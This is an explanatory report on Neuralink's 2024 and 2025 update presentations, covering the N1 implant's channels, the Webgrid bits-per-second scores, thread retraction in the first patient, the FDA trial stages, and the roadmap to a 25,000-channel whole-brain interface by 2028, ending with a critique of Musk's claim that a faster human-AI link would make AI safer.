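# Neuralink's 2024 and 2025 update presentations and its roadmap to a whole-brain interface

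## What is Neuralink's implant, and how is its performance measured?

Neuralink is an American company that develops brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a machine or send signals from a machine into the brain. Elon Musk founded it in 2016 with eight scientists and engineers. Its main device, the N1 implant, is a wireless unit about the size of a US quarter that sits in an opening in the skull and records from the brain's outer layer through 1,024 electrodes. The company's first product, Telepathy, uses the implant to let people with paralysis control a computer by thinking about movement. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, a man with quadriplegia, became the first person to receive the implant. Musk regards artificial intelligence as a threat to humanity, and in the long term he hopes to make it less dangerous by linking human brains closely to machines.

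Neuralink announces much of its progress in streamed presentations. The list of updates on its website starts with a launch event in July 2019, followed by progress updates in August 2020 and November 2022. Two more followed on 10 July 2024 and 27 June 2025, after the company began operating on people.

Neuralink's early events give some idea of how far to trust its dates. In 2019 the company expected to start human experiments in 2020. In August 2020 it showed a pig, Gertrude, with an implant that picked up activity from neurons linked to her snout. At the 2022 event Musk said that the company had "been working hard to be ready for our first human", as *Elon Musk’s Neuralink says cleared for first human test of brain implants* reported the following year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected an application for human trials in 2022, over concerns that included the lithium battery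 and the chance that the wires would migrate through the brain. It gave permission in May 2023, so the 2019 forecast was off by at least three years. The number of electrodes also fell, from up to 3,072 in the 2019 prototype to a third of that in the version implanted in Arbaugh.

### From an imagined movement to a cursor

A spinal cord injury can stop the brain's signals from reaching the muscles without damaging the motor cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that sends commands for movement. When Arbaugh imagines moving his hand, neurons there still fire. DJ Seo, Neuralink's co-founder and president, and Bliss Chapman, a software engineer there, explained what happens after the neurons fire in a long interview in August 2024, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*.

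A neuron at rest holds a voltage difference between its inside and outside. If its inputs push that voltage past a threshold, channels in its membrane open and charged particles flow through, causing a brief jump in voltage called a spike. Many neurons in the motor cortex have a preferred direction, such as left or up, and spike more when the person intends to move that way. The combined spikes of enough of these neurons show which way the person wants to move.

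An electrode can pick up a neuron's spikes only from within about 100 micrometres, roughly the width of a hair. Beyond that, the spikes of any single cell are lost in the background. A cube of brain tissue of that width holds around 40 neurons, but Seo said that in practice an electrode registers two or three at most, partly because most neurons are quiet most of the time. He compared the problem to following a football game from outside the stadium, where the cheering gives a rough sense of who is winning, but hearing what the players say to each other takes a microphone next to the huddle. Electrodes on the scalp are like listeners outside the stadium. Neuralink puts its electrodes inside the tissue, on flexible wires thinner than a hair, called threads. Because the range is so short, electrodes stop picking up spikes when threads pull back from the brain after surgery, which is known as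 thread retraction.

The N1 has 64 threads. Each thread has 16 electrodes spaced 200 micrometres apart, so it samples several depths of the cortex. Every electrode has its own line for recording or stimulating, called a channel. Neuralink measures progress on its roadmap mainly by the number of channels.

The threads lead to a custom chip in the implant. It samples each channel a little under 20,000 times a second and stores each sample as 10 bits, producing about 200 million bits a second in total. Sending all of that by radio would use power and generate heat, and an implant must not warm the surrounding tissue by as much as two degrees Celsius. So the chip discards nearly all of the data. It compares the incoming signal with a template of a spike (how deep the voltage dips, how far it recovers, and how long this takes) and transmits little more than the channel and time of each spike.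 Chapman said the team had also begun to use a cruder measure, the power of the signal in the frequency band where spikes occur. This picks up activity from neurons too far away to give distinct spikes, but it requires sending more data.

The implant sends the result over Bluetooth to a phone or computer, where an app decodes it. The app must first be calibrated. The user watches a cursor and imagines pushing it right, left, up and down, while a neural network learns which patterns of spikes go with which instruction. The network then runs on live data and produces cursor movements and clicks in the format of an ordinary mouse, so existing programs work unchanged. Chapman put the delay from spike to cursor movement at about 22 milliseconds. A command from the brain takes about 75 milliseconds to move a hand, and Arbaugh told the team that the cursor sometimes moved before he felt he had intended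 it to.

Errors in cursor movement are easier to correct than false clicks. If the decoder briefly gets the direction slightly wrong, the user sees the cursor drift and steers it back, but a false click may close a window or send half a message.

A deeper difficulty with calibration is what Chapman called the labelling problem. Nobody can observe what a paralysed person is trying to do from one millisecond to the next, so the training data rest on assumptions about it. Those assumptions can even be better to train on than a perfect record of movement. In monkeys that could move a real mouse, a decoder that learned to predict the actual hand movement did worse than one that assumed the animal was heading straight for the target. Chapman said explicitly that more channels would not solve this problem by themselves, which matters for a roadmap based on channel counts. A decoder also gets worse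 over time as the signals shift, so the user has to recalibrate or adapt.

### Why a robot inserts the threads

The older standard device for recording inside the cortex is the Utah Array, a small bed of 64 to 128 stiff needles, each with an electrode at its tip. A surgeon positions it by hand and drives it in with a pneumatic hammer. In the usual design, a bundle of wires runs out through the skin, and that opening is a common source of infection.

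Neuralink's threads are less than five micrometres thick and widen from 16 micrometres at the narrow end to 84. The company hopes that such soft threads will damage the brain less and last longer than rigid needles, though Seo acknowledged that the longevity of such electrodes remained an open question. Surgeons can't handle the threads reliably, so the company's R1 robot inserts them. It catches a tiny loop at the end of each thread with a needle, pushes the thread to a programmed depth, and withdraws the needle, leaving the thread in place. The system uses cameras and software to suggest insertion points that avoid blood vessels, and a person can move the points.

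The robot does only part of the operation. Before surgery, a brain scan taken while the patient imagines wiggling a hand shows where the threads should go. A surgeon opens the scalp, drills through the skull and cuts the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. Then the robot inserts the threads one at a time, and the surgeon fixes the implant in the hole and closes the skin over it. Arbaugh's operation lasted about three and a half hours, including around 30 minutes to insert the threads. Seo also gave a commercial reason for using the robot, saying there are too few neurosurgeons to treat the millions of people Neuralink hopes to reach.

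### Reading and writing

Telepathy only reads from the brain, but the N1's electrodes can also write to it. To write, the chip passes a small current through an electrode, which shifts the voltage around nearby neurons until some of them fire. Blindsight, Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, depends on writing to the part of the brain that handles vision.

Reading from neurons and writing to them share hardware but little else. A decoder can learn from examples without anyone understanding what each neuron does, and the user can see its mistakes on a screen and correct them. To write, engineers have to know which neurons to activate for a given experience, and the current reaches whichever cells are near the electrode. Success with a cursor is therefore good evidence that the threads, chip and surgery work, but weak evidence that people will get useful sensations from stimulation.

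### Bits per second

Neuralink's usual measure of performance is bits per second, or BPS, the rate at which a user conveys choices to a computer. The test is a game called Webgrid. One square on a grid lights up, the user clicks it, another lights up, and so on. Neuralink's *Play Webgrid*, a public version of the game, derives the score from the net number of correct targets per minute, the size of the grid and the number of click types. Chapman gave the formula in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview and credited the test to the late Krishna Shenoy's laboratory at Stanford. For left clicks only it is:

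BPS = log₂(N) × (C − I) / T

Here N is the number of squares, C the number of correct clicks, I the number of incorrect ones and T the time in seconds. The logarithm expresses how much one choice conveys. Picking one of two squares conveys one bit, one of four conveys two bits, and each further doubling of the grid adds one more. (Some versions use N − 1, to set aside one square as a delete key. On a large grid the difference is negligible.)

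The public game has a grid of 35 by 35, or 1,225 squares, and log₂(1,225) is about 10.3, so every net correct click adds about 10.3 bits. A score of 8 BPS is 480 bits a minute, or about 47 net correct clicks, one every 1.3 seconds. A player who hits 60 targets and misses 13 in a minute gets the same score as one who hits 47 with no misses. On a grid of 36 squares, 8 BPS would take about 93 net correct clicks a minute, though on much bigger targets.

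Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that Arbaugh scored 4.6 BPS in his first research session, which the company called a world record for cursor control with a brain-computer interface, and 8.0 some weeks later. Neuralink's engineers score about 10 with a mouse. It is unclear whether 4.6 was a record, because Chapman himself put the best human result before Neuralink at between 4.2 and 4.6, depending on which paper one reads and how one interprets it. In October 2026 Neuralink reported a new record of 11.32, which would be about 66 net clicks a minute on the 35-by-35 grid.

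These are best scores, and the chart in the 2024 update likewise plots each day's peak. The scores also depend heavily on the player. Arbaugh sometimes practised, unprompted, from two to six in the morning, and Chapman named Arbaugh's dedication as one of the main reasons for his results. The records therefore show what a determined person can do with the device, not the speed a typical participant usually reaches.

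Comparisons between companies are even harder. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second...*, reported that rate for the Connexus device made by Paradromics, a rival. The rate is some twenty times Neuralink's figure, but it comes from a preclinical benchmark, which measures how much information gets through the interface without a human user choosing targets on a screen. Much of the information is lost between the interface and the user's choices. The N1 takes in some 200 million bits of raw voltage data every second, while a very good user selects targets at about ten bits per second.

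### From feasibility study to approval

An implant that works in a few people is still far from being a product. In May 2023, Neuralink obtained an investigational device exemption, which a company needs to test an unapproved device of this kind in people in the United States. The FDA describes the exemption as a way to use the device in a clinical study and collect data on its safety and effectiveness.

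Early feasibility studies are small first trials in which the maker can still change the device's design between patients. The FDA recommends them for brain implants because bench and animal methods for testing such devices are lacking, as RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported when the agency's guidance was in draft. Neuralink's PRIME study, in which Arbaugh was the first participant, is an early feasibility study. A later pivotal trial is meant to supply the main evidence for an application to sell the device. Neuralink received permission to start one, called LINK, in November 2026, three and a half years after its first exemption. Permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant, and even a successful trial would not automatically bring approval, as Silverman pointed out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Victor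 Krauthamer, a former FDA official, warned that getting from first trials to wide use "usually takes years" (Fortune, 2023).

Breakthrough Device designation is separate from these stages. Neuralink announced it for Blindsight in September 2024 and for a speech device in May 2025. The FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* says that a designated device gets priority in review and its maker gets more chances to consult the agency's experts, but the device must meet the same standards of safety and effectiveness as any other. A company can apply at any time before it files for marketing. The designation does not allow a company to operate on people. Musk said that Neuralink had a designation in July 2020, almost three years before the FDA allowed a human trial. By the end of 2025 the agency had granted 1,246 designations and authorised 185 of the devices for sale, about 15 percent. Many of the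 others are recent and may still be authorised.

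## What did the July 2024 presentation report and promise?

Neuralink streamed its July 2024 update on X while it was preparing to operate on a second person. Musk appeared with Seo, Chapman, the neurosurgeon Matthew MacDougall and a colleague who leads work on applications. Arbaugh appeared only in video clips. A machine-made transcript, Neuralink's *Elon Musk Neuralink Update* (2024), covers nearly an hour of talk but has garbled names and no speaker labels.

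The team confirmed that only about 15 percent of the channels in Arbaugh's implant still worked. That is about 154 of its 1,024 electrodes. In May the company had written that "a number of threads" retracted in the weeks after surgery, without saying how many. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reported a figure from Arbaugh. At one point Musk said that 15 percent of the threads were working, but the share of working threads could differ from the share of working channels, because a thread that slips partway out can leave its deepest electrodes in useful tissue.

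### What Arbaugh could do with the channels he had left

Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident at a lake in 2016. Before the operation on 28 January 2024, he used a computer by tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth, according to Vance in *The Merge*. The clips showed him playing the strategy game Civilization on an ordinary MacBook while talking to an online audience. He also played speed chess, and made cat memes on a plane.

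In some weeks he used the implant for up to 70 hours. Neuralink had reported a similar week in May, with 35 of 69 hours spent on research sessions and 34 on personal use. The battery limited his use because it lasted four to five hours and took 45 minutes to recharge. The team had put the charging coil in a beanie that he could switch on by voice, so he did not have to wake anyone at night.

Musk said Arbaugh had reached twice the world record for cursor control. The presenters said one of Neuralink's monkeys had scored about 8.5 bits per second and that Arbaugh had beaten it. Chapman put the best earlier human result at 4.2 to 4.6 bits per second. A score slightly above 8.5 is about twice the low end of that range but less than twice the high end, so Musk's claim depends on which earlier score is used.

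The record also leaves out speech. By then academic groups had built decoders that turn the brain activity of attempted speech into text. Under constrained conditions, researchers have decoded words and sentences from motor cortex recordings at close to the rate of natural speech, according to *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of the field. On a 36-key screen keyboard, eight bits per second would give under 20 words a minute, while people usually talk at around 150. Arbaugh's implant was very good for pointing and clicking, which he needed to run a computer, but it was not the fastest way to turn brain activity into language.

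Musk complained that the media call a glass "10% empty" when it is 90 percent full. The comparison was wrong for the electrodes, most of which had stopped working, but fair for cursor speed. Arbaugh's daily best rose from about 4 bits per second to 8 in the first days, fell to about 2 when the threads retracted, and then returned to around 8 with most of the electrodes still silent. Neuralink restored the speed mainly by changing software. It made the recording algorithm more sensitive to the pooled activity of many neurons, and improved the decoder and the user interface.

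The participant scored 8 with most of the threads in place and 8 again with 15 percent of the channels, so channel count was not what limited his cursor speed. The team argued instead that more channels would help with fast typing, because neurons in the motor cortex do not all represent the same movement and more electrodes give a better chance of picking up each finger separately.

The presenters said Arbaugh had also spent hundreds of hours working out how to imagine or attempt a movement of his wrist. But Leigh Hochberg, a neurologist who has run several trials of brain-computer interfaces, told Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* that he sometimes judges a device by how little its users can say about how they did something.

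### Why the threads pulled back, and the planned remedies

Some air enters the skull in any brain operation. A pocket of it remained in Arbaugh's skull, and Neuralink thought it had moved under the implant and pushed the brain away, using up slack in the threads. Surgeons usually lower the carbon dioxide in a patient's blood, which shrinks the brain and gives them room to work. In the next operation, Neuralink planned to keep carbon dioxide normal or slightly raised so that the brain kept its full size. Leo and Roy (2024), in *Neuralink says tiny wires of brain chip in first patient now stable*, described this as reducing carbon dioxide to a normal level, but the change was to stop lowering it below normal.

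The implant is also thinner than the average skull, so its underside sat higher than the inner surface of the bone. This left a gap that the threads had to cross and that the brain could bulge into. To disturb as little tissue as possible, the surgeons had not reshaped Arbaugh's skull. MacDougall said they would now sculpt the bone so that the bottom of the implant sat flush with its inner surface, which would reduce the tension on the threads. Neuralink had built a tool to do this.

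A human brain is much bigger than those of the animals Neuralink had tested, and it moves more. Once the skull was open, the team saw the brain move about 3 millimetres in total, toward and away from the robot, with each heartbeat and breath. The electrodes on a thread also span 3 millimetres, so an error of that size could put a whole thread at the wrong depth. The presenters called this a small challenge and said they had already upgraded the robot to handle it.

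The team also planned to change where it inserted the threads. The cortex is built in layers that follow its folds down into the brain, so a thread inserted beside a fold can run parallel to the layer it is supposed to cross. The team would aim for the middle of the crest between folds so that the threads crossed layer five, the layer it most wanted to record from. This would make the electrodes that stayed in more useful, though it would not stop threads from retracting.

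They would also insert threads at a range of depths, so that some electrodes would end up in the right layer even after a retraction, and the deepest threads would show how far each part had slipped. They gave no depths in the stream. Hypertext's *Neuralink prepares for second patient as device almost fails first* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the threads would go 8 millimetres deep, compared with 3 to 5 millimetres in Arbaugh. The precaution is sensible, but the human motor cortex is only about 4 millimetres thick, so a thread at the full depth would probably start with some of its electrodes too deep to be useful, leaving fewer working channels.

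Seo said that by July tissue had grown around Arbaugh's threads and anchored them, and that the threads were "more or less very stable". Musk said the team saw no signs of neural damage. A colleague qualified this, saying that each insertion does a little damage, visible only under a microscope in brain tissue from a dead animal.

One of the presenters introduced the new depths by saying, "Now that we know retraction is a possibility". Two months earlier, Reuters' *Musk's Neuralink has faced issues with its tiny wires for years* (2024) had reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that the company had known about the problem for years. Three said that animal tests before the human trial had shown that the wires might retract, and that Neuralink had judged the risk too low to justify a redesign. One said the company had given the FDA those results. The sources were anonymous,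 and Neuralink did not respond to requests for comment. The company already knew about retraction before 2024, but the two accounts can be partly reconciled if it expected the fault to be rare and underestimated how much worse a larger, more mobile brain would make it.

Neuralink's remedies changed the surgery but kept the basic design of the threads. According to the same sources, anchoring the threads in the brain could tear tissue if they came loose or if surgeons had to remove the device. Neuralink wants its implants to be replaceable, and the team had replaced the device in one pig three times. Musk said on the stream that nobody would want an iPhone 1 in their head forever.

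Robert Gaunt, a neural engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, told Reuters that the threads' movement so soon after surgery was disappointing but not unforeseen, and that the first days, weeks and months are probably the most vulnerable time. The presenters compared the rigid Utah Array to a bed of nails and called the way surgeons hammer it in "somewhat barbaric", but granted that it works. Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, found that most of the Utah arrays in 14 people kept decoding intended movements, for up to 7.3 years, whereas Neuralink's threads had been in a person for a little over five months at the time of the presentation.

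### More threads, the same number of electrodes

Musk said the next device would have 128 threads with eight electrodes each, instead of 64 threads with 16 each, and that this could double the bandwidth. Both versions have 1,024 electrodes in total. Leo and Roy reported that the new device would need half as many electrodes, but only the number per thread is halved.

Any doubling would therefore have to come from better placement, a condition Musk did state. Suppose only half the electrodes on a 16-electrode thread lie at a useful depth, so the current implant has 512 useful electrodes. If the robot could put all eight electrodes of every shorter thread at that depth, the new implant would have 1,024, spread over twice as many sites.

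The new layout leaves a smaller margin for error. At the present spacing, eight electrodes cover 1.4 millimetres of depth, while 16 cover 3. If an eight-electrode thread slips back by 1.5 millimetres, none of its electrodes remains within the depth range it first covered, while a 16-electrode thread keeps half of its electrodes within its original range. The new layout makes sense only if the threads stay where the robot puts them, and most of Arbaugh's threads had not stayed in place.

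The device after that would have about 3,000 channels, but the transcript gives no date for it. *In Vivo Penetrating Microelectrodes for Brain Electrophysiology* notes that Neuralink's early prototype had already recorded from that many channels in rats. It is harder to fit that many into a sealed, wireless implant without heating the brain.

### The forecasts

Musk said that, if things went well, the number of people with implants would reach the "high single digits" in 2024 and thousands within a few years, depending on regulators and technical progress. According to a copy of his post by forum user Sigmetnow (2024) in *Neuralink*, he wrote the next day that "over 1000 is achievable in 2026", apparently meaning recipients. In early August he was still talking about eight more implants by the end of the year, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful'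 human Neuralink implant*.

On 5 February 2025, Neuralink said that three people had received its implant over the past year. The Debrief's *Neuralink's First Human Trials Mark One Year of Control Through Telepathy* lists them as Arbaugh, Alex and Brad. Silverman reported that in November 2026 the company put the total at more than 30, still far short of a thousand.

Musk's forecasts for speed were bolder and had no dates. He expected the rate to rise from about 10 bits per second to a megabit per second and, "many years from now", to a gigabit per second with a whole-brain interface. A megabit per second is about a hundred thousand times Arbaugh's rate. The N1's radio link carries only a few hundred kilobits per second of compressed data, according to *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), so the present device could not transmit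 a megabit per second even if a user could produce data that fast.

Musk estimated that people send their devices less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. He attributed the low rate to the use of hands, and suggested that people with implants would eventually send whole concepts "uncompressed". Nobody on the stream described an experiment supporting this idea. In August he gave a nearer-term target of 100 or perhaps 1,000 bits per second in the coming years.

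Other promises were closer to what the team had already done. The next implant would run for about eight hours on a charge. Users would get more kinds of click, faster text entry and, with the FDA's agreement, control of wheelchairs and robotic arms. Musk also wanted the operation to be as automatic as laser eye surgery and to take no more than ten minutes. Arbaugh's had taken three and a half hours. Asked about repairing paralysis, one presenter said that a second implant in the spinal cord had restored natural-looking limb movements in animals, but told viewers not to expect this soon. Musk described psychosis and memory loss as faults in a biological computer that an implant could fix, but offered no evidence for this.

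### The second participant

Alex, a former automotive technician with a spinal cord injury, received his implant later in July and went home the next day. He moved a cursor within five minutes of first connecting the device. On the first day he beat the best score for any non-Neuralink interface, and on the second he designed a mount for his charger in 3D software. Neuralink reported in August that it had seen no thread retraction in him. The precautions it listed included reducing brain motion during surgery and leaving a smaller gap under the implant.

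Musk estimated that about 400 of Alex's 1,024 electrodes, or 39 percent, were giving signals, more than two and a half times Arbaugh's share. The other 600 or so gave none even though Alex's threads had reportedly stayed in place, so retraction cannot be the only reason for missing signals. An electrode may have no active neuron within range, and if the surgeons varied the depths as planned, they would have placed some electrodes outside the best layer.

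Alex's good first month is encouraging for the remedies as a group, because Arbaugh's threads had retracted within weeks. But Alex was still in the period that Gaunt considered the riskiest. The team also changed several things at once in a single patient, so nobody can tell which change helped, or whether Alex was lucky.

Outsiders had little to check this against. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'* complained that updates were slow and came at the company's discretion, and that the May post gave the retraction a single paragraph. On the stream, the team promised to share how brain tissue responds to the threads. Neuralink later submitted a paper on its first three participants to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review* reported. On 1 December 2026, a commentator,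 The Drey Dossier, wrote that the company had yet to produce it. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found that the safety evidence for such implants in general was fragmented, with small, sometimes overlapping patient groups and incomplete long-term follow-up.

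## What did the June 2025 presentation show, and what would a whole-brain interface be?

By its next update, on 27 June 2025, Neuralink had put implants in seven people, up from three in February. Four had spinal cord injuries and three had ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons at the Barrow Neurological Institute in Phoenix had done six of the seven operations. Musk said that every implant was "working, and working quite well". Neurotech Reports, an industry newsletter, quoted him but noted that Blackrock Neurotech, an older company, had put implants in far more people. By "working", Musk presumably meant that each participant could use the device, as Arbaugh could with only about 15 percent of his implant's channels working.

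### What the participants did

Arbaugh said he was learning languages, relearning maths and writing with the implant, which he used for up to 100 hours a week. Alex turned on his television by himself for the first time in two and a half years. He also controlled a virtual robot hand to play rock-paper-scissors against his uncle, and later moved the physical hand of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Brad, who has ALS and can't speak, had relied on an eye-tracking system that did not work for him outdoors. Geeks Around Globe's *Neuralink 2025* quotes him as saying, "I go outside now." Mike, who also has ALS, used design software to keep working from home as a survey technician.

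The biggest technical advance over 2024 was the control of two virtual joysticks. Alex and another participant, RJ, played the shooter Call of Duty with one joystick for walking and one for aiming. This requires control in four dimensions, compared with two for a cursor, and the player also has to press buttons. Seo said in an interview the same day that the decoder still used fairly simple machine learning, and that the decoder and the user's brain adapt to each other. According to TBPN Digest's *Neuralink co-founder DJ Seo* (2025), he also said that the seven participants' brain signals had features in common, which might shorten calibration for new users. He mentioned early signs of superhuman performance but gave no details.

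Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* called the demonstrations live. The participants did control the devices in real time, but at least some of the footage was old. For example, the footage of Arbaugh's surprise at breaking the cursor record on his first day dates from early 2024. A clip of a game is good evidence that a person can play it with the implant, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed, how long setup took, or how well the player did against people using ordinary controllers.

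Neuralink's usage figures are more informative. Participants used the device for an average of more than 50 hours a week, according to TradingKey's *Musk Reignites the Brain-Computer Interface Revolution*. People would be unlikely to use a device that much if it did little for them, though some of those hours were probably research sessions.

### A faster robot

The company also showed a second-generation surgical robot that inserts a thread in about 1.5 seconds. The earlier robot took 17 seconds, as IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment* reported. For the present implant's 64 threads, this cuts insertion time from about 18 minutes to about a minute and a half, a small saving in an operation that Seo said takes around three hours.

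Insertion speed matters much more for the implants Neuralink wants to build next. With 16 electrodes on each thread, 25,000 channels would need about 1,560 threads. The old robot would take more than seven hours to insert them, and the new one about 40 minutes. TradingKey also reported that the new robot can place electrodes more than 50 millimetres below the surface of the brain. The human brain is roughly 140 millimetres wide, so a thread inserted that deep from the side would reach most of the way to the middle.

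### The roadmap

The team set out a plan for the next three years. In *Neuralink implants BCI in 7 patients, unveils roadmap for whole brain interface*, Chang and Chen described the plan as leading to a whole-brain interface by 2028. Neuralink uses that term for an interface that can read from and write to any region of the brain.

| Year | Channels | Growth on the previous year | Planned step |
|---|---|---|---|
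| 2025 | 1,024 | – | An implant in the speech area of the cortex |
| 2026 | 3,000 | 2.9 times | First Blindsight participant |
| 2027 | About 10,000 | 3.3 times | A further rise in channel count |
| 2028 | More than 25,000 | 2.5 times | Several implants, reaching any region |

Some reports give 9,000 channels for 2027, three times the 2026 figure. McGill's *2026 Annual Report* gives 10,000 instead and links the 2028 device to psychiatric and cognitive uses.

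A month later, Bloomberg News reported on documents Neuralink had shown investors, which gave a different timetable. The company expected US approval for Telepathy by 2029, followed by 2,000 operations a year and at least $100 million in annual revenue, according to Health Tech World's *Neuralink targets 20,000 brain chip patients by 2031*. Blindsight would launch in 2030, when the annual totals would rise to 10,000 operations and over $500 million. By 2031, Neuralink expected 20,000 operations a year and at least $1 billion in revenue, with five large clinics and a third product, Deep, for tremors and Parkinson's disease, according to Reuters' *Neuralink targets $1 billion revenue by 2031, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). The revenue figures are the number of operations multiplied by $50,000, a price Neuralink called conservative, as quoted in *Neurotech Notables #36*.

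The two timetables don't contradict each other, because the roadmap gives dates for technical steps and the investor documents give dates for sales. Blindsight's planned launch, for example, is four years after its first participant. Neuralink planned to have a whole-brain interface in 2028, a year before it expected to be allowed to sell Telepathy, its implant for moving a cursor. The people with the 25,000-channel device would be volunteers in early trials. The version of Telepathy on sale in 2029 would probably have far fewer channels, since a pivotal trial takes years and tests a more or less settled design.

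Neuralink plans to move on to healthy users later, and said in September 2025 that it hoped to put a device in a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025).

### How much of the brain is "whole"?

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so 25,000 channels would be one for every 3.4 million. Other ways of counting give better coverage. If every electrode picked up three neurons, the most Seo thought realistic, they would record about one neuron in 1.1 million. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and the cortex has only about 16 billion, or 640,000 per channel. If each implant has 25,000 channels, five implants would have 125,000, or one for every 690,000 neurons in the brain. These figures assume that every channel works, but only about 39 percent of Alex's did in his first month.

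Coverage is also small by volume. Each electrode can record from a sphere of about 0.004 cubic millimetres, so 25,000 electrodes would cover about a tenth of a cubic centimetre in a brain of roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres. Since the device would record from less than one part in ten thousand of the brain, "whole-brain" can only mean that surgeons could put threads in any region they chose.

Going from 1,024 channels to 25,000 in three years means multiplying by about 2.9 every year. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found from five decades of experiments that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years, or grown around 10 percent a year. At that pace, a 24-fold increase would take 34 years. Later counts show faster growth, especially for methods that use a microscope to watch neurons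 light up as they fire. Those methods usually require genetically altering the neurons, so they are of little help for a human implant in the near future.

The historical trend is a weaker argument against the roadmap than it looks, because it is based on the number of neurons recorded, and a company can add channels much faster by building a bigger device. Neuralink's 2019 prototype already had about 3,000 channels. In April 2024, its rival Precision Neuroscience temporarily placed four thin films with a total of 4,096 electrodes on one patient's brain.

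It is harder to fit so many channels into a sealed implant without overheating the brain. At the N1's sampling rate, 25,000 channels would produce about five billion bits of raw data a second. In an implant of the same size, each channel would have to run on about a twenty-fourth of the power an N1 channel uses.

Precision also disputes that hardware is the right measure. Its co-founder Benjamin Rapoport, who earlier helped found Neuralink, recalled that the US government's BRAIN Initiative once set a target of recording a million neurons simultaneously, forty times the number of channels on Neuralink's 2028 roadmap. He argued that a whole-brain interface is "more fundamentally, a data milestone", according to Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026). In October 2026 his company published an atlas combining recordings from 70 surgical patients at more than 100,000 places in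 the brain and spinal cord. The company described the coverage as functionally, though not anatomically, complete.

Such an atlas could help a decoder work in a new patient with less training. But it covers the nervous system only by combining data from many people, each with electrodes on a small part of it for a short time, so nobody in the study had anything like a whole-brain interface. Precision's electrodes also lie on the surface and are cleared for less than 30 days' use, so the company has its own reason to play down implanted hardware.

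### Could a sample of neurons be enough?

Neuralink's best answer to the arithmetic is that nobody needs to record every neuron. A poll of a thousand people can predict an election in a country of millions because the question is simple and many voters think alike. Similarly, when a monkey reaches for a target, a few shared patterns account for most of the activity that researchers record in its motor cortex. If the activity of a million neurons were a mixture of only ten underlying signals, a few dozen well-chosen neurons might be enough to recover all ten. The number of neurons needed would depend mainly on the number of signals and how noisy the neurons were, and much less on the size of the brain. Arbaugh's return to 8 bits per second with about 154 channels fits this well.

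Researchers call the number of underlying signals the dimensionality of the activity. *The curse of dimensionality in motor cortex*, a January 2026 preprint that Neuralink lists among its research, reports that unsupervised estimates of dimensionality "do not converge but instead scale with the number ...". Unsupervised estimates use only the neural activity, not information about what the person was doing. If there were only the ten signals, the estimate should level off at ten as more neurons are recorded. Instead it keeps rising, so earlier estimates may have been low partly because they were based on fewer neurons.

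This is a reason to expect that more channels will pick up something new, as Neuralink's roadmap assumes. It also makes it harder to say that 25,000 channels, or any other number, would capture what matters. The extra dimensions might be useless to the user. Some could be noise, or activity unrelated to anything the person wants to do, and an estimate that ignores behaviour can't distinguish these from useful signals. More channels help a patient only if they improve decoding, and for cursor control the improvement seems to stop at a fairly low channel count. Speech probably needs more channels.

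The polling argument also works only for the population sampled. A poll of a thousand Texans is a poor guide to how Norwegians will vote, and electrodes in the motor cortex can't stand in for electrodes in regions that deal with memory or mood. This is a good reason for Neuralink to want several implants, and perhaps a better one than increasing the total number of channels.

### Would a faster link make AI safer?

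Musk wants a whole-brain interface to help people guide AI, as well as for medicine. MuskWiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, a collection of his remarks, traces the idea to a 2016 interview in which he called people "bandwidth limited" and said that spreading access to AI should go together with a fast link to the cortex. He gave a fuller argument to Lex Fridman in 2024. He estimated that human output averages less than one bit per second over a day, while an AI can communicate at terabits per second. For the AI, he said, dealing with a person is "like talking to a tree", which makes it hard to find out what the person wants. He argued that implants would enormously increase the rate of human output, and that the "collective human will" could then guide AI better.

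His figure of one bit per second for human output is about right. That is 86,400 bits a day, or some 17,000 words at roughly one bit per letter of English, which is a plausible amount for a person to say in a day. But this daily average includes time spent sleeping, listening and having nothing to say, when a faster connection would not increase output.

The argument also depends on the limit being in the hands and mouth, where an implant could get around it. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argued that the limit is in thought. They estimated the information rate of many human activities and kept getting about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in something like a billion. Fast typing comes to about 10. The rate is similar when the hands do nothing, as when a competitor in a blindfold Rubik's cube contest studies the cube before solving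 it. The cube can be in any of about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 65 bits, so a champion who memorises it in five and a half seconds takes in about 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that he could just use a telephone.

Neuralink's results so far are compatible with this, since even its record of 11.32 is close to 10. But Webgrid players pick targets one at a time, so the game would be a poor way to discover a faster kind of communication, if one exists.

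There are two decent replies to Zheng and Meister. One is that they measured deliberate choices, which are only part of what the brain does. A pianist's brain controls many muscles at once and corrects them continuously, which may take far more than 10 bits per second. Reading those signals could help people control robot hands, but it would be less useful for telling an AI what they want, since the pianist could not report most of those corrections.

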